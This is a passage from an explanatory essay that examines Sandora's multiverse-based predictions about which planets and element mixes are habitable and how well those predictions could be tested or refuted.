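So if all stars were equally habitable, we would be extremely unusual. A flat prior for γ lowers the result further, to about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

Sandora then supposes that complex life needs photosynthesis, which requires starlight of suitable wavelengths, and that the number of observers is proportional to the entropy of the starlight a planet receives over its star's lifetime. Stronger gravity still produces more stars, but for comparable stars the entropy each planet receives falls as γ to the power −17/4, which outweighs the increase in stars. The probability for γ rises to 0.32, and the probabilities for α and β are 0.19 and 0.45. If both assumptions hold, complex life should be most common where planets receive the most usable starlight.

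In 2019 Sandora expected the space telescopes TESS and CHEOPS to find suitable planets, and the James Webb Space Telescope to check the atmospheres of several Earth-sized ones for mixtures of gases that suggest life. A link between life and starlight would show up only in a large sample of inhabited planets. Finding that many probably requires a more powerful telescope, such as HabEx or LUVOIR, two proposals that NASA has since drawn on for its planned Habitable Worlds Observatory.

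### Carbon, nitrogen, phosphorus and metals

In the 2023 paper on element abundances in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, Sandora and four colleagues, including Luke Barnes and Geraint Lewis, asked which elements life should need. They kept the two starlight conditions, with a narrower range of wavelengths, because these conditions give acceptable probabilities for all five constants they varied.

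The clearest result is that our universe is unusually rich in carbon and oxygen compared with magnesium and silicon, two main ingredients of rock. If the mix of elements didn't matter to life, only about 0.012% of observers would find a ratio as high as ours.

Sandora and colleagues then tried two limits on the ratio of carbon to oxygen. Above 1, nearly all the oxygen near a young star combines with carbon, and planets form from carbides and graphite rather than silicate rock. Below 0.5, very little hydrogen cyanide forms, and most proposed routes to the first RNA require it. They calculated that the ratio stays between these limits if the energy of the Hoyle state is at most 8.9 keV below or 3.7 keV above its real value.

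| Carbon-to-oxygen ratio that life needs | Probability for the energy of the Hoyle state | Probability of as much carbon and oxygen, relative to rock, as we find |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.456 | 0.00012 |
| Below 1 | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 0.301 | 0.287 |

Only the last condition makes both observations probable. Sandora and colleagues therefore predict that planets with much more or much less carbon than Earth's neighborhood are uninhabitable. Astronomers could test this by looking for signs of life on planets whose stars have unusual ratios, although a planet's own ratio can differ from its star's.

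The high probabilities in the last row are less impressive than they look. The allowed window is 12.6 keV wide, and 3.7 keV of it lies above our value. If energies are spread evenly across the window, 29% are higher than ours, which is almost exactly what the table shows. Any narrow window with our value well inside it would give a similar result. The probability also depends on the exact limits of the window. In the simulations by Huang, Adams and Grohs, carbon overtakes oxygen only when the level drops by about 35 keV. Using that as the lower limit would reduce the 29% to about 10%.

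The case for the condition therefore rests on the 0.012% probability. The researchers acknowledge that, because they calculated seven probabilities, one of them was about seven times more likely to be this small by chance. Multiplying the probability by seven still gives less than 0.1%. But this correction covers only the seven quantities they calculated, not other unusual features of our universe that they might have noticed instead.

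If life requires more magnesium than silicon, our universe is right at the edge of the allowed range, which gives probabilities of about 0.001. So if the multiverse explanation is correct, planets with slightly less magnesium than silicon should be about as habitable as Earth.

The results for other elements are weaker. The second column shows how much each condition reduces the product of the five probabilities.

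| Condition | Reduction | Prediction | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life needs plentiful nitrogen | 268 times | Nitrogen-poor planets can be habitable | Look for life on very large rocky planets without plate tectonics, or planets that received little material from farther out |
| Life is proportional to phosphorus | 6.8 times | Phosphorus-poor planets can be habitable | Look for life around phosphorus-poor stars |
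| Planets with over 1.9 times Earth's ratio of metal to rock are uninhabitable | 7.3 times | Metal-rich planets can be habitable | Look for life on unusually dense rocky planets |

Nitrogen has the largest effect because it is barely stable. If α were 3.4% larger, ordinary nitrogen would decay into carbon, leaving less than 0.4% of the nitrogen. Raising α by only 0.7% would turn most sulfur into phosphorus, making phosphorus about 50 times more common. If the amount of life were proportional to the amount of phosphorus, we should expect to live in one of those phosphorus-rich universes. The method makes no clear prediction for sulfur or iron.

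These predictions also depend on one another. Sandora and colleagues' strongest prediction is that life needs a particular ratio of carbon to oxygen. They report that if it does, a need for nitrogen or phosphorus is compatible with the multiverse, which removes much of the reason for two of their other predictions. A finding that complex life needs plentiful nitrogen would therefore be evidence against the multiverse only if the carbon-to-oxygen ratio turned out not to matter.

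### Particle physics, galaxies and the origin of life

The September 2025 paper adds the density of galaxies and the efficiency of star formation, and examines which theories of physics are compatible with the multiverse. The choice of theory matters because it can change how common each set of constants is.

In freeze-out theories, dark matter particles annihilated one another until the expansion of space made collisions too rare. Sandora pairs several theories of dark matter with theories of baryogenesis and tries 4,500 combinations of habitability conditions with each pair. With the most successful pair, 32 combinations keep every probability above 0.1. With freeze-out dark matter and high-energy baryogenesis, no combination does, because most observers should then live in much denser galaxies than ours. But the best combination for that pair reaches 0.08, so Sandora doesn't consider the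 pair strongly disfavored. Detectors such as LUX-ZEPLIN look for freeze-out particles, but Sandora sees little hope of testing theories of baryogenesis soon.

The strongest result concerns grand unified theories, in which electromagnetism, the weak force and the strong force have equal strengths at some very high energy. The condition for equality depends on the masses of very heavy particles. The probabilities hardly change if these masses are the same in every universe. But if they vary, a universe with a 1% larger α is almost four times more common, other things being equal, according to Sandora's formula for a common version of the theory. The smallest probability then drops from 0.206 to 8 × 10⁻¹³. The planned Hyper-Kamiokande detector in Japan will look for proton decay, which many of these theories predict. Detecting this decay would support unification, but wouldn't show whether the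 heavy masses vary between universes.

Sandora also compares proposals for what supplied the energy or ingredients for the first life, including lightning, hydrothermal vents, comets and asteroids. High-energy protons from the Sun fit poorly with almost every set of conditions. Extreme ultraviolet light and panspermia, in which life arrives from another planet or star system, also fit poorly, though less consistently. Laboratory experiments could show which sources make the necessary molecules, and surveys could show whether life is more common around stars that emit more protons or ultraviolet light.

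Finally, dangers from the rest of the galaxy should be rare. If supernovae ruin just 1% of planetary systems in our universe, the probability of our density of galaxies is 0.024, and if they ruin 10% it is 0.004. Nearby stars and the giant black holes in galaxies cause similar but mostly smaller problems for the theory. Geologists could test part of this by looking for traces of nearby supernovae in rocks that date from mass extinctions. Astronomers could check whether crowded parts of our galaxy have fewer inhabited planets.

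### Life in unfamiliar places

A May 2025 paper in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* responds to the complaint that anthropic reasoning assumes life like ours. Suppose that unfamiliar environments outnumber Earthlike ones by n to 1, and that each has r times as many observers on average. The chance that a random observer lives somewhere Earthlike is then

1/(1 + rn).

For this to be at least 5%, r must be at most 19/n. For example, red stars outnumber yellow ones by 7 to 3, so if we are typical, red stars can't be more than about 8 times as habitable as yellow ones.

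Considering other universes can make such a limit much stricter. Rogue planets, which orbit no star, are far more common relative to Earthlike planets in some other universes than in ours. In our universe alone, a rogue planet could be up to 0.31 times as habitable as an Earthlike one. The limit falls to 0.0005 when Sandora counts all universes, and to 10⁻⁸ when Sandora also requires that typical observers find constants like ours. Planets covered in deep water can be at most 0.27 times as habitable as rocky ones when only our universe is considered, and only about 0.015 times under the strictest test. NASA's Roman Space Telescope can detect rogue planets, but it can't detect whether anything lives on them.

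The same paper predicts that life doesn't need ice that floats. Water ice would sink if the bonds between water molecules were 2% weaker, and if life did need floating ice, our constants would be improbable under every set of conditions that Sandora tried. Other liquids, such as ammonia, may therefore be suitable for life. NASA's planned Dragonfly mission will study the chemistry of Saturn's moon Titan, which has lakes of methane and ethane. Any life that used these liquids could still consist of carbon compounds.

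### Leslie's prediction about carbon

The philosopher John Leslie made the bolder prediction that if the strong anthropic principle and the multiverse are correct, no one will discover life with a non-carbon chemistry. The reasoning is that the energy of the carbon resonance needs an anthropic explanation only if observers are rare in universes without much carbon.

Leslie also predicted that evidence of fine-tuning would continue to accumulate, and that calculations would confirm that galaxy formation is sensitive to the expansion rate. The record so far is mixed. In recent simulations, a Λ ten times ours hardly reduces the number of stars, and work on universes without stable deuterium has weakened another supposed case of fine-tuning. Leslie further predicted that physicists would increasingly treat early changes of state in the universe as random, and that theories in which many universes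 arise would hold up.

Finding silicon-based life would disprove the claim that all life needs carbon, and with it the assumption behind Barrow and Tipler's weak principle. The effect on the multiverse explanation would depend on how common carbon-poor universes are and how many observers they contain. In the invented example from the section on carbon, carbon-poor universes outnumbered carbon-rich ones by 2.75 to 1. They would need about seven times as many observers per universe as carbon-rich ones before our position became improbable at the 5% level. If carbon-poor universes were 1,000 times more common than carbon-rich ones, they would need only a fiftieth as many observers per universe.

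We could infer little about those numbers from one discovery. Silicon microbes on a single planet would show that such life is possible, but not how often it arises or whether it ever becomes intelligent. Biologists would also have to show that this life began independently of carbon-based life and didn't depend on carbon compounds made nearby. A second independent origin within reach of our telescopes would at least suggest that such life isn't extremely rare. Finding silicon life would have almost no effect on the explanation of Λ, which requires galaxies and stars but not carbon.

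The discovery also wouldn't directly contradict Sandora's prediction, which concerns the ratio of carbon to oxygen on planets. Silicon life on a planet with an ordinary ratio would be consistent with that prediction, but carbon-based life on a graphite planet would not.

If no one finds non-carbon life, Leslie's prediction will have succeeded, but we would expect the same result in a single universe because of carbon's chemical advantages. Failing to find non-carbon life is also hard to interpret while biologists know of life on only one planet.

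### What a failed prediction would show

Sandora acknowledges that the priors are assumptions, but argues that the number of observers usually changes much faster than the prior. This is convincing for simple priors, since even a flat prior for γ leaves the verdict on equally habitable stars unchanged. It is less convincing for priors that come from a detailed theory. In a grand unified theory, letting the heavy masses vary instead of fixing them reduces the smallest probability by a factor of more than 10¹¹, even though the requirements for life stay the same.

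The series leaves out universes whose laws have a different form from ours, because Sandora considers calculations for them intractable and untestable. The paper on elements also leaves out universes with our laws but no stable deuterium, because nothing in our universe resembles them and so including them would produce no new tests. That is a reason to leave them off a list of things to look for, but not to leave them out of the probabilities. If most observers live in such universes, our constants are unusual regardless of what life needs in our universe.

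Another concern is the number of ways to combine the conditions. In the September 2025 paper, only 1.4% of the 34,074 combinations tested keep every probability above 0.1. Sandora presents this as evidence that the multiverse makes demanding predictions, since most combinations would refute it. But 1.4% is still about 480 combinations, so if an observation ruled out some of them, the multiverse would still be compatible with the rest.

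The series' preferred combination of conditions for life has already changed once without any new observation of life. Through May 2025, the combination was a narrow range of starlight, habitability proportional to the entropy a planet receives, and a suitable ratio of carbon to oxygen. When Sandora added star formation and let the density of galaxies vary, the probability for γ under that combination fell to 0.004. It rose to 0.285 when Sandora also assumed that asteroids brought the ingredients for life, an assumption that had not fitted before. The limits on rogue planets and waterworlds are based on the old combination, and Sandora says that such limits must be recalculated if their assumptions become disfavored.

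The prediction about carbon has become less firm too. In 2023, all but one of the combinations whose probabilities were all above 0.01 required a particular ratio of carbon to oxygen. By September 2025, several of the best combinations required a particular ratio of magnesium to silicon instead. Finding life on a carbon-rich planet would therefore no longer rule out every acceptable combination.

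In 2019 Sandora wrote that a single failed prediction would be strong evidence against the multiverse. That would be true if the prediction held under every acceptable combination, prior and measure, and we were typical observers. Sandora now describes most of the predictions as conditional and expects to revise them as knowledge of habitability improves. Each revision may be reasonable, but a failure would be much stronger evidence if Sandora had fixed the combination before astronomers made the observation.

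Successful predictions can gradually strengthen the case for the multiverse. If a prediction has an even chance of being right under a rival theory, its success can at most double the odds in favor of the multiverse. Twelve such successes could raise the odds by a factor of about 4,000 if they were independent, but the predictions about carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus are not. Some researchers already have geological and chemical reasons to doubt that carbon-rich planets are habitable, so confirming that they are uninhabitable would raise the odds by less than a factor of two.
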